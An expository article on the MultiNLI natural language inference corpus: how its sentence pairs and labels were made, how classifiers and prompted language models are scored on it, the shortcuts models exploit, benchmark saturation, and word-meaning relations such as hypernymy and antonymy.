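# The MultiNLI corpus and the linguistic phenomena that natural language inference requires

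## The inference task and its three labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. Researchers have used it since the mid-2000s to test how well computer programs handle meaning. Its standard benchmark is MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 English sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They argued that a program must handle many linguistic phenomena to succeed at the task, including relations between word meanings (lexical entailment), words of quantity such as "all" and "some" (quantification), expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference), and the language of possibility and obligation (modality).

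Each item in the task pairs a premise, which is a text the judge accepts as given, with a hypothesis, which is a sentence the judge weighs against the premise. The judge chooses one of three labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) defined them for its volunteer raters. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral if it could be either.

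| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Priya travelled by train today. | entailment | Taking a train this morning is travelling by train today. |
| Priya found a seat on the train. | neutral | The premise fits with her sitting and with her standing. |
| Priya spent the whole morning at home. | contradiction | She cannot have done that and caught the 7:40. |

The label describes how the premise relates to the hypothesis, not whether either is true. Even if Priya did find a seat, neutral is still the right label, because the premise doesn't settle whether she did. Likewise, a false premise can entail a hypothesis. Neutral covers plausible additions like the seat, unlikely ones (Priya met her cousin on the platform) and unrelated sentences.

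Entailment also has a direction. If the sentences in the first pair are swapped, the label becomes neutral, because "Priya travelled by train today" does not establish which train she took or where she was going. Two sentences entail each other only when they make the same claim. Contradiction holds in both directions, since if the truth of one sentence rules out the other, the reverse is also true. A program that only measured how similar two sentences are, and gave the same answer in either order, would therefore fail at the task even if it measured similarity perfectly.

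### What counts as following

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible case in which the premise is true. NLI has mostly used a looser relation called textual entailment, which holds when a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave this idea its working form in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) from PASCAL, a European research network, where they based entailment on what people would ordinarily infer, given common background knowledge.

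One of the organisers' own pairs shows the difference. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo and six others, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers pointed out that this does not strictly follow, since he could have been badly wounded in the shooting and died some months later, in 1994. They still marked the pair as a true entailment because nobody would read the sentence that way. Their guidelines accepted inferences that were very probable, even if not certain, but rejected any hypothesis with a part the text did not support. In practice, it is not always easy to tell whether a hypothesis is slightly uncertain or adds a small unsupported detail.

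Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish three relations that readers conflate. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" in every possible case too, but only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests, but does not guarantee, that some did not, because a speaker who knew that everyone had passed would normally have said so. If annotators choose the label by vote, they can label all three as entailment. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy" and object that people make systematic reasoning errors, so a model could score well by copying them.

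The argument for the looser standard is practical, since someone who uses a program to check whether a document answers a question wants to know what a sensible reader would conclude from it. Christopher Manning, whom Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote, argued in 2006 that the judges should be awake, careful and moderately well informed, but not semanticists. That answers part of the objection, because a careful reader makes fewer of the mistakes, but it doesn't resolve the case of the students and their exam. MultiNLI falls between the two standards. Its writers were crowdworkers, not logicians. They were asked for a sentence that was "definitely correct", which sounds strict, but they were also told to use what they knew about the world.

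### From the RTE challenges to SNLI

The 2005 workshop was the first of the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of contests with shared test data. PASCAL's organisers released 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half of them true entailments. Sixteen groups entered systems, which scored between 50% and 60% accuracy. Answering "true" every time would have scored 50%, and a simple program outside the contest, which did little more than count shared words, reached 56.8%. Several entrants had built logical provers, but the organisers noted that some of the best results came from rather naive comparisons of words. The fourth challenge, in 2008, split the "not entailed" answer into contradiction and unknown, which produced the three labels used today. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues report in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the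 next round kept both the two-way and the three-way task. The name "natural language inference" became more common at about the same time, after Bill MacCartney's 2009 doctoral dissertation.

These collections were too small to train a neural network on. The first gave entrants only its 567 development pairs to learn from. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a large enough collection, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors",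 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Because workers wrote one sentence per label, the three labels are equally common. The photograph also helped to establish what both sentences were about, which is a problem of coreference.

Captions are limited to describing what a camera can see. Williams and colleagues observed that words such as "yesterday", "know" and "should" were so rare in SNLI that a model could score almost as well without handling them. MultiNLI used the same procedure but replaced the captions with ten kinds of written and spoken English.

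The RTE organisers had practical applications in mind for this task. A question-answering system asked "What does Peugeot manufacture?", for example, has to recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory supports the answer "cars". Search, summarisation and the evaluation of translations need the same kind of judgement. Bowman and colleagues made a more theoretical case for the task, arguing that entailment and contradiction are central to every aspect of meaning, from single words to whole texts.

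Williams and colleagues also argued that NLI is a good way to measure understanding. A system that translates or answers questions must solve other hard problems besides understanding, such as producing structured output or retrieving things from memory, so its failures are difficult to interpret. In NLI the output is one of three labels, and the only hard part left is working out what the sentences mean. This is good reason to expect that a system which understands both sentences will do well, but it does not establish that a system which does well must have understood them. Much of the later dispute about MultiNLI concerns that second claim.

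### How a classifier produces a label

An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns one of the three labels, usually with a probability for each label. One widely used design starts from an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Later classifiers of this kind followed the design of BERT, an encoder from Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018).

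An encoder first learns from ordinary, unlabeled text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes training in which a word in a passage is hidden and the model has to guess it from the words on both sides. Training for NLI comes afterwards, when a pair passes through the model as follows.

1. The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two sentences. It also tags every word as belonging to the first sentence or the second.
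2. The encoder processes the whole sequence in layers (24 of them in the larger version of BERT). In each layer it recomputes the numbers for every word in the light of all the other words, in both sentences.
3. The program takes the final list of numbers at the front marker, 1,024 of them in the larger BERT, as a summary of the pair.
4. An output layer turns the summary into three scores, one per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

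If *C* is the summary and *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, the scores are *z* = *CW*ᵀ, and the probability of label *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

Suppose that for Priya and her seat the scores are 0.5 for entailment, 2.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then 17.5%, 78.6% and 3.9%, and the classifier returns neutral. During training, the program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Here the penalty is 0.24 if the correct label is neutral and 3.24 if it is contradiction. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Training adjusts both the 3,072 numbers in the table *W* and the 340 million in the rest of the larger BERT. Some implementations use a slightly bigger attachment. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, puts two small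 layers on top of the encoder and trains only the last of them from scratch.

The simplest model that Williams and colleagues tried on MultiNLI added up the numbers for the words of each sentence separately and then compared the two totals, losing word order before the comparison began. BERT processes the two sentences together, so "seat" in the hypothesis can interact with "train" in the premise from the first layer on. The classifier never receives a definition of entailment. It learns only from sentence pairs and their labels, so using any regularity that connects the pairs to the labels will lower the penalty, whether or not that regularity has to do with inference.

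A general-purpose language model needs no output layer for the task, because the prompt can contain the instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis supplied the premise and the hypothesis, asked "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?", and requested a one-word answer. Other prompts explain the labels. The prompt in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) defines each label in one line, and neutral means that the premise does not determine whether the hypothesis is true or false.

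The researcher can read the model's answer directly or look at the probability that the model assigns to each of the three label words as its next output. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, used these probabilities and divided each by the sum of the three. If a model gives "entailment" 0.30, "neutral" 0.15 and "contradiction" 0.05, with the remaining 0.50 spread over all other words, the results are 60%, 30% and 10%. These look like a trained classifier's probabilities, but they also reflect how readily the model produces each word.

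### What accuracy means with three labels

Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's label matches the gold label, the one counted as correct. If the three labels are equally common, random guessing scores about 33%, and so does always giving the same label. MultiNLI's label counts are very slightly uneven after checking, and Williams and colleagues found that always choosing the most common label scored about 36%.

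Chance accuracy depends on the number of labels, which makes scores from different tests hard to compare. An accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score in the two-way challenge of 2005, but two fifths of the way on a test with three balanced labels. Merging labels also changes the baseline. When Bowman and colleagues counted neutral and contradiction together as "not entailed", a program that always gave that answer was right on 66% of SNLI. A simple system that measured how many edits separate the two sentences did only slightly better, at 71.9%.

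On MultiNLI, the larger BERT reached 86.7% accuracy in 2018. In tests from November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 87.8% for RoBERTa-base, a later encoder of the same type that they had trained on the corpus. Prompted models without this training ranged widely, with 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, 81.5% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for Muse Glimmer 30B. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute Muse Glimmer's low score to a bias toward one answer, which it gave for 63% of the pairs, so the score reflects its inference ability less than it seems to. Among the small models that Dikaios and colleagues prompted, each model's best result ranged from 50.4% for Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to 80.9% for Gemma 2 (9 billion).

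Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Labeling a neutral hypothesis as entailment lowers accuracy as much as labeling it as contradiction, but only the first error would lead someone to believe that the premise supports the hypothesis when it doesn't.

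## How MultiNLI was built and what its scores measure

Paid workers wrote sentences for MultiNLI and chose the labels, and a model's score is the rate at which it agrees with those labels. The meaning of a score therefore depends on how the workers wrote and labeled the sentences.

### From source text to gold label

Williams and colleagues drew the premises from ten kinds of text, meant to approximate the full range of American English. Nine came from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of writing and transcribed speech. These are face-to-face conversations, telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development, articles from the magazine *Slate*, Berlitz travel guides, and short pieces on language from *Verbatim*. The tenth is fiction by Agatha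 Christie, Isaac Asimov and others. They removed duplicates, formulas, bibliographic references, lists and anything under eight characters, and left the rest unchanged, so some premises are fragments, such as "8 million in relief in the form of emergency housing." The average premise has 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, and the longest has 401.

As in SNLI, a worker saw one premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The corpus was written by 387 people through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. The instructions came in five versions to suit the different genres, each with its own examples. Williams and colleagues had feared that workers would disagree about whether two sentences concerned the same event, such as whether two reports of a sinking described the same boat. SNLI's instructions were meant to avoid this problem by relying on the concreteness of image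 captions, but much of MultiNLI's text was far more abstract. After some trial rounds, however, agreement on government prose was nearly as high as on captions.

In this procedure, workers wrote each sentence to fit a label they had been given. Nobody asked them for a sentence whose label depended on "must", or on the difference between "most" and "all". Such words appear in MultiNLI because they were in the source texts or because a worker happened to use them.

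The process ended there for the training pairs. Each development and test pair went to four more workers, who each chose a label. The researchers labelled one pair in a hundred themselves and paid a dollar bonus whenever a worker's choice matched theirs. The gold label is the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the pair's writer. In one pair from *Slate*, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Three of the four checkers chose neutral, since a person can eat dairy without loving cheese, and one chose entailment. The gold label is neutral, so a model that answers entailment, as the fourth checker did, gets no credit.

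| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| An individual label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| The gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| The vote overrules the writer | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No label gets three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The labels are about as reliable as SNLI's, even though the texts are far more varied. But on two pairs in five, at least one of the five annotators disagreed with the others. The 88.7% figure also slightly overstates the annotators' reliability, because each person's label is one of the votes that decide the gold label, so a pair with a gold label can't score below 60%.

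No panel voted on the training labels. If one had, and had overruled the writers as often as panels did on the checked pairs, it would have changed about 22,000 of the 392,702 labels.

Besides the training pairs, the corpus has 20,000 development pairs for tuning a model and 20,000 test pairs for the final evaluation. No premise appears in more than one of the three sets. The training pairs come from only five genres (fiction, government, *Slate*, telephone and travel), while the development and test sets each have 2,000 pairs from each of the corpus's ten genres. Half of each of these two sets is therefore matched, meaning that its genres also appear in the training data, and the other half is mismatched. Researchers usually report accuracy on each half, with matched first. Williams and colleagues kept the test labels private, so researchers must submit their predictions to a website for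 scoring.

### What the phenomenon tags count

To find out what kinds of understanding the corpus tests, Williams and colleagues tagged the development pairs automatically. They used a parser, a program that identifies parts of speech, to find pronouns, modal verbs, negation and comparatives. They used word lists to find other phenomena, including quantifiers such as "many", "all", "few" and "some", and belief verbs such as "know", "believe" and "think". They then measured how models trained on MultiNLI did on the pairs with each tag. Two of those models appear below. The bag-of-words model adds up the numbers that represent each sentence's words. ESIM, one of the best models on SNLI at the time, compares the words of one sentence with the words of the other.

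| Tag | Share of SNLI pairs | Share of MultiNLI pairs | Bag-of-words accuracy | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34% | 68% | 66% | 73% |
| Quantifiers | 33% | 63% | 66% | 73% |
| Modal verbs | under 1% | 28% | 65% | 72% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% | 67% | 75% |
| Belief verbs | under 1% | 19% | 64% | 71% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% | 61% | 69% |
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | about 65% | about 72% |

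The frequencies support the decision to replace captions. The accuracies are harder to interpret because they vary little from one phenomenon to another. ESIM did as well on pairs with a modal verb as on pairs in general, and scored only three points lower on pairs with comparatives. Both models did better than usual on negation, and Williams and colleagues suspected that the models were using it as a clue. Of the pairs with negation, 48% are contradictions, so a model can gain accuracy by favoring that label when a pair contains a word like "not".

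A tag means that a word is present somewhere in the pair, but the label may not depend on that word. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its modal tag with a pair whose label doesn't depend on the modal. The premise states that higher government saving adds to the resources available for investment and may push interest rates down. The hypothesis is that more government saving means more resources for investment. The pair gets the tag because of "may", but the hypothesis restates only the part about resources, which has no modal. The label would be the same without the words about interest rates.

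Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs, by hand where a word list was not enough. One of their tags comes close to recording whether the inference depends on a phenomenon. It applies if the hypothesis contains a pronoun or other expression that a reader has to resolve using the premise. They found this in 6% of pairs, whereas 68% of the development pairs contain a pronoun. The two tags are defined differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives an idea of how far counting words can overstate how often a phenomenon matters.

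A model that can't handle modality could still score higher on MultiNLI than BERT did in 2018. If the label depended on a modal verb in 3% of pairs, and the model got all of these wrong and 92% of the rest right, its accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.892, or 89.2%.

The row for modal verbs would show the failure more clearly, but would still understate it. If those 3% all lie within the 28% of pairs that have the tag, the model gets (0.25 × 0.92) / 0.28 = 82% of the tagged pairs right. It fails on every pair where the verb matters, about one in nine of those tagged, but 82% looks like only a moderate weakness with modal verbs. ESIM's accuracy didn't drop at all on modals. The tags can't show whether it handled the important ones as well as it handled everything else, or whether there were too few of them to affect the score.

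The hand-tagged sample has the opposite problem, since its more informative tags are rare. The strongest single system for which Nangia and colleagues had pair-by-pair results scored 73.5% on the matched test set. On the matched part of the tagged sample, it correctly labeled 75% of the pairs with modals, 83% of those that required resolving a reference, 50% of those with antonyms, and 33% of those that required reasoning about quantities or times. The last figure is no better than guessing, but that tag covers only 3% of the matched pairs, which is at most 30 pairs.

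### The GLUE diagnostic set

Another approach is to write pairs whose label depends on the phenomenon. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this for *GLUE*, a benchmark that combines MultiNLI with eight other language tasks. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each as lightly as possible to produce two versions that differ in one respect. They labelled each pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, which gave 1,100 examples. The tags for the phenomena fall under four headings: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world.

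One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". With the longer sentence as the premise, the label is neutral, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. With the shorter sentence as the premise, the label is entailment, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one not flying. The sentences differ by only two words, so counting shared words doesn't help predict either label. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did no better than chance on this set.

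The labels are uneven (42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction), so Wang and colleagues used a correlation between predicted and gold labels in place of accuracy. With *s* examples, of which the model gets *c* right, and with *p*ₖ and *t*ₖ as the number of times that label *k* occurs among the predictions and among the gold labels,

*R* = (*cs* − Σ*p*ₖ*t*ₖ) / √[(*s*² − Σ*p*ₖ²)(*s*² − Σ*t*ₖ²)].

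A perfect model has an *R* of 1. A model that guesses without regard to the sentences scores about 0, however much it favours the most common label. On 100 examples with the label shares above, a model that answers entailment 60 times and each of the other labels 20 times, and is right 55 times in total, has an *R* of 0.30.

Wang and colleagues ran their MultiNLI classifiers on the set without further training. The table gives *R* multiplied by 100 for three of the classifiers. In "downward contexts", such as the scope of "not", a claim about a general term also holds for a more specific one. For example, if no dogs are allowed, then no poodles are allowed.

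| Model | MultiNLI accuracy (matched) | Whole diagnostic set | "All" and similar words | Double negation | Coreference | Downward contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 56.0% | 9 | 3 | 13 | 28 | −11 |
| Recurrent network, reading each sentence separately | 70.3% | 21 | 70 | 4 | 21 | 12 |
| The same network with word-by-word comparison and pretrained word representations | 76.9% | 28 | 85 | 42 | 33 | −3 |

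Six language researchers who labelled 100 of the examples averaged 80. The best classifier got more than three quarters of the matched test pairs right, but its score on these examples was much closer to guessing than to the researchers' average. It scored lower on downward contexts than the weaker network above it. Wang and colleagues examined the predictions and found that models with word-by-word comparison had learned to treat a deleted word, or a more general term, as a sign of entailment. This works in ordinary sentences but gets the direction of entailment wrong under a negation.

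Models scored high on "all" and similar words in the diagnostic set partly through the same kind of shortcut, since spotting the word was often enough to get the label right. Wang and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so they advised against comparing categories with one another or using the total score to predict how a model will do in use. A low score in a category is still good evidence that a model can reach high accuracy on MultiNLI without that skill.

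Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GLUE's successor, reports that the top diagnostic score was 42 by mid-2019. Models had improved on double negation but could still do worse than chance on "or" and on downward contexts. SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic examples but merged neutral and contradiction into one label. On that version, people scored an estimated 77, while BERT scored 23 when trained only on the small RTE collection and 38 when trained on MultiNLI first. BERT's improvement suggests that models learn something about these phenomena from MultiNLI, even if its own test set is a poor measure of how much. *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) reports a score of 57.9 for RoBERTa-large.

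### Scores from 2017 to 2026

In the early RepEval contest, five teams had to turn each sentence in a pair into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two. The best entry, which combined several models, reached 74.9%. By 2018 the corpus's web page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman), listed 82.1% as the best published result, from OpenAI's first GPT model. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported results for BERT and a successor trained on several tasks together. Dikaios and colleagues collected the published figures for later models. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) reported the most recent high score in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*. They converted Gemma 2, a Google model built to generate text, into an encoder and trained it on MultiNLI.

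| Year | Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| 2017 | Best RepEval entry | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| 2018 | GPT | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| 2019 | Multi-task successor to BERT | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 90.2% | – |
| 2019 | T5 | 92.2% | – |
| 2025 | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 92.2% | 92.1% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points in about two years and then stopped rising. The scores from 2026 are lower, but they come from different kinds of experiment. OLMo 3 scored 89.3% by answering from a prompt, without training on the corpus. In *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) compared a logic-based system with an encoder that had only 33 million parameters. The encoder was trained on 30,000 pairs and still scored 79.1% on the matched half and 80.3%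 on the mismatched half, well above the best model of 2017.

The plateau is at about human level. Nangia and Bowman gave new crowdworkers 20 practice examples, collected five labels for each of up to 500 test pairs, and took the majority vote. It agreed with the gold label on 92.0% of matched pairs and 92.8% of mismatched ones. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2.5 points either way, so the scores of T5 and Gemma 2 cannot be distinguished from the human score. A majority vote is also a higher standard than a single annotator, who matched the gold label on MultiNLI 88.7% of the time, a figure that RoBERTa passed in 2019. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises human baselines as unreliable. One of its main cases is SuperGLUE, where many baselines rest on the majority vote of five workers on 100 items.

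Much of the remaining 8% probably comes from the labels. On matched pairs where all five of Nangia and Bowman's workers agreed, their answer was the same as the gold label 98.5% of the time, and BERT's was 96.4% of the time, ten points above its usual score. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that a much larger model's errors were mostly on pairs that people also dispute. If a second panel of careful people reproduces only 92% of the gold labels, a model that scored 97% would have to be predicting how one particular group of five had voted. This explanation works less well for BERT on the mismatched half, where it got 90.8% of the undisputed pairs right and people got 99.2%.

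Part of a high score also comes from learning what this corpus counts as neutral or contradictory. Nangia and Bowman trained BERT-large on smaller samples of MultiNLI, and its matched accuracy was 61.8% with 500 examples, 66.5% with 1,000 and 76.4% with 5,000, against 86.7% with the full training set. The crowdworkers had seen only 20 examples. Some of the model's 25-point gain between 500 examples and the full set must be real skill at inference, which it also has to learn, but the experiment can't separate that from familiarity with how MultiNLI's crowdworkers wrote and labelled the examples.

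The mismatched half was meant to catch models that had adapted too closely to their training data. Williams and colleagues expected a gap to open between scores on the two halves as models improved, but it never became large. Models may have learned something about inference that holds for both travel guides and fundraising letters. Or they may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, since only the source of the premises changes between the halves, and workers from the same group wrote all the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions. Tests on other collections support the second explanation. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review, concludes that models trained on such a corpus generally reach human level on unseen items from it, and cites work in which BERT's accuracy fell significantly on inferences from elsewhere.

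### Why laboratories stopped reporting it

By July 2019 the best average score on GLUE was 88.4, above Nangia and Bowman's estimate of 87.1 for people. SuperGLUE kept only GLUE's two hardest tasks and left MultiNLI out. Developers of large language models then stopped using inference tests almost entirely. Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3, in 2020, was the only major release with a published inference score. That score was for part of Adversarial NLI, a harder collection whose writers tried to make models fail. Dikaios and colleagues observe that attention moved to tests of general knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU.

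The way people use the newer models probably contributed too. BERT learned from all of MultiNLI's training pairs, while a general-purpose model usually gets a prompt and perhaps a few examples. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and all did poorly on MultiNLI without an example in the prompt. Accuracy improved sharply with one example and levelled off at about ten. A laboratory that tested its new model on MultiNLI in the usual way could have published a lower score than BERT's.

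In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. To keep very large test sets from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items.

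The five best matched scores in Suganthan and colleagues' comparison are 92.2, 92.1, 92.1, 91.1 and 91.0. On the 9,815 matched development pairs that have a gold label, the saturation index is 0.91, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as very high. This result depends heavily on the index using the square root of the number of pairs. With the full number, the 1.2-point gap between the first and fifth scores is three standard errors, and the index is close to zero. MultiNLI can therefore still separate a T5 with 350 million parameters from a Gemma with 9 billion, but it can't rank the top three, and a one-point difference would hardly help anyone choose a model.

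Madaan and colleagues argue that laboratories gave up on the benchmark too early. When prompts included a few examples, MultiNLI scores clearly separated small from large models within each family, and a 70-billion-parameter model improved steadily on the benchmark during training. Because the premises come from public sources, they also checked whether the models' training text contained the test pairs, and found no sign that such overlap had raised scores. But one of the two models they checked never scored above chance on MultiNLI, so it had no gain for the check to detect.

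Developers of small encoders still report MultiNLI, usually as one column of GLUE. *NeoBERT* (2025), which introduced one such encoder, describes GLUE as prone to overfitting and notes that models passed its human baseline long ago. Recent scores also tend to come from the development set, because its labels are public. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) used the development set for that reason, and set aside 5% of the training pairs for tuning so that the development pairs stayed unseen. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) instead reports the best development score from a range of training settings, which favours whichever setting happened to suit those pairs. The effect is probably small, but it is enough to change the order of leading scores that differ by a tenth of a point.

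## Lexical entailment: inferences that rest on word meaning

Lexical entailment is a relation between the meanings of two words that can license an inference from one sentence to another. Every poodle is a dog, so "Tom owns a poodle" entails "Tom owns a dog". Williams and colleagues could not identify such cases with the automatic tags they applied to MultiNLI. They could use a word list to find "must" or "all", but almost any noun, verb or adjective can take part in lexical entailment, which depends on how a word in the premise relates to a word in the hypothesis.

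"Dog" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "poodle", and "poodle" is a hyponym (a more specific term) of "dog". "Poodle" and "beagle" are co-hyponyms because they share a hypernym. Synonyms have the same meaning, and antonyms have opposite meanings. WordNet, a large database of English words, records many of these relations, and researchers use it to build tests and to supply programs with word knowledge.

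Lexical entailment is different from similarity. Neural networks learn about words largely from the contexts they appear in, and "hot" and "cold" both appear near "water", "weather" and "meal". Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, call this the distributional paradox of antonyms, because a system that learns from context treats words that exclude each other as similar. It treats synonyms as similar for the same reason. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) notes that a writer can usually swap the words in either kind of pair without making the sentence odd. Association is an even looser relation. "Farmer" and "tractor" are associated, but a sentence about one doesn't establish anything about the other. Similarity also lacks the direction of entailment, which holds from "poodle" to "dog" but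 not the reverse.

### Seven relations between words

MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, listed every way two words can be related when each is treated as the set of things it applies to. Two sets divide the world into four regions: things in both, things only in the first, things only in the second, and things in neither. Each region can be empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. MacCartney and Manning set aside nine of these as too rare to matter, because they require a word that applies to nothing or, like "exists", to everything. The table shows the remaining seven, with *U* standing for the set of all things.

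| Relation | Definition | Word pair (*x*, *y*) | Label when *y* replaces *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | couch, sofa | entailment |
| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | crow, bird | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | bird, crow | neutral |
| Negation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| Alternation | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* ≠ *U* | cat, dog | contradiction |
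| Cover | *x* ∩ *y* ≠ ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo | neutral |

The labels apply to a plain statement about one thing, such as "This is a crow". Replacing *x* with *y* keeps a true statement true if every *x* is a *y*, and makes it false if nothing is both. In the three neutral rows, something that is *x* may or may not be *y*. The word "no" reverses the direction of entailment, as in the downward contexts of the GLUE diagnostic set, and "every" does the same for the noun that follows it.

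Most antonyms belong under alternation rather than negation, because both can be false of the same thing. Soup can't be both hot and cold, but it can be lukewarm, so knowing that it isn't hot doesn't establish that it is cold.

The contradiction rows also depend on the rest of the sentence. "This animal is a cat" rules out "This animal is a dog", but "Priya fed a cat" does not strictly rule out "Priya fed a dog", because she may have fed both. MacCartney and Manning class "eats cats" and "eats dogs" as independent for this reason. SNLI treats such pairs differently because its guidelines required workers to assume that both sentences describe the same event, as Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) explain in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. A president's visit to Alabama therefore contradicts a visit to Mississippi. The older RTE collections made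 no such assumption, so the pair would be neutral there.

When the premise and hypothesis differ in several words, the relations between those words combine. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), an entailment should have only equivalent or more general words in the hypothesis, a more specific word tends to make the pair neutral, and one opposition can produce a contradiction even if the other words match. For example, the premise "A poodle slept on the couch" entails "A dog slept on the sofa" but is neutral with respect to "A dog slept on the leather sofa". It contradicts "A cat slept on the sofa" if both sentences describe the same event. Two sentences can also share all their words without either entailing the other, as with "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

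### Cases that strain the table

The seven relations hold between meanings, and many words have more than one meaning. A crane can be a bird or a machine, so whether "Tom photographed a crane" entails "Tom photographed a bird" depends on context, such as whether he was at a lake or a building site. The relation is harder to determine for abstract words. MacCartney and Manning give the example of "system" and "approach", whose relation depends on a subjective judgement about sense and topic. A new system for teaching children to read might well be a new approach, but a new heating system is not.

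Adjectives usually narrow the noun they modify. Every red car is a car, so deleting "red" from the premise preserves its truth, while adding "red" makes a claim that the premise doesn't support. Linguists call such adjectives subsective, because they pick out a subset. "Alleged" is not subsective, because an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. The inference from "alleged thief" to "thief" is therefore labeled neutral. "Fake" is usually privative, meaning that it excludes the noun. A fake gun is ordinarily not a gun, and "He was carrying a fake gun" would then contradict "He was carrying a gun". A program that predicts entailment whenever an adjective is deleted gets both the "alleged" and "fake" cases wrong.

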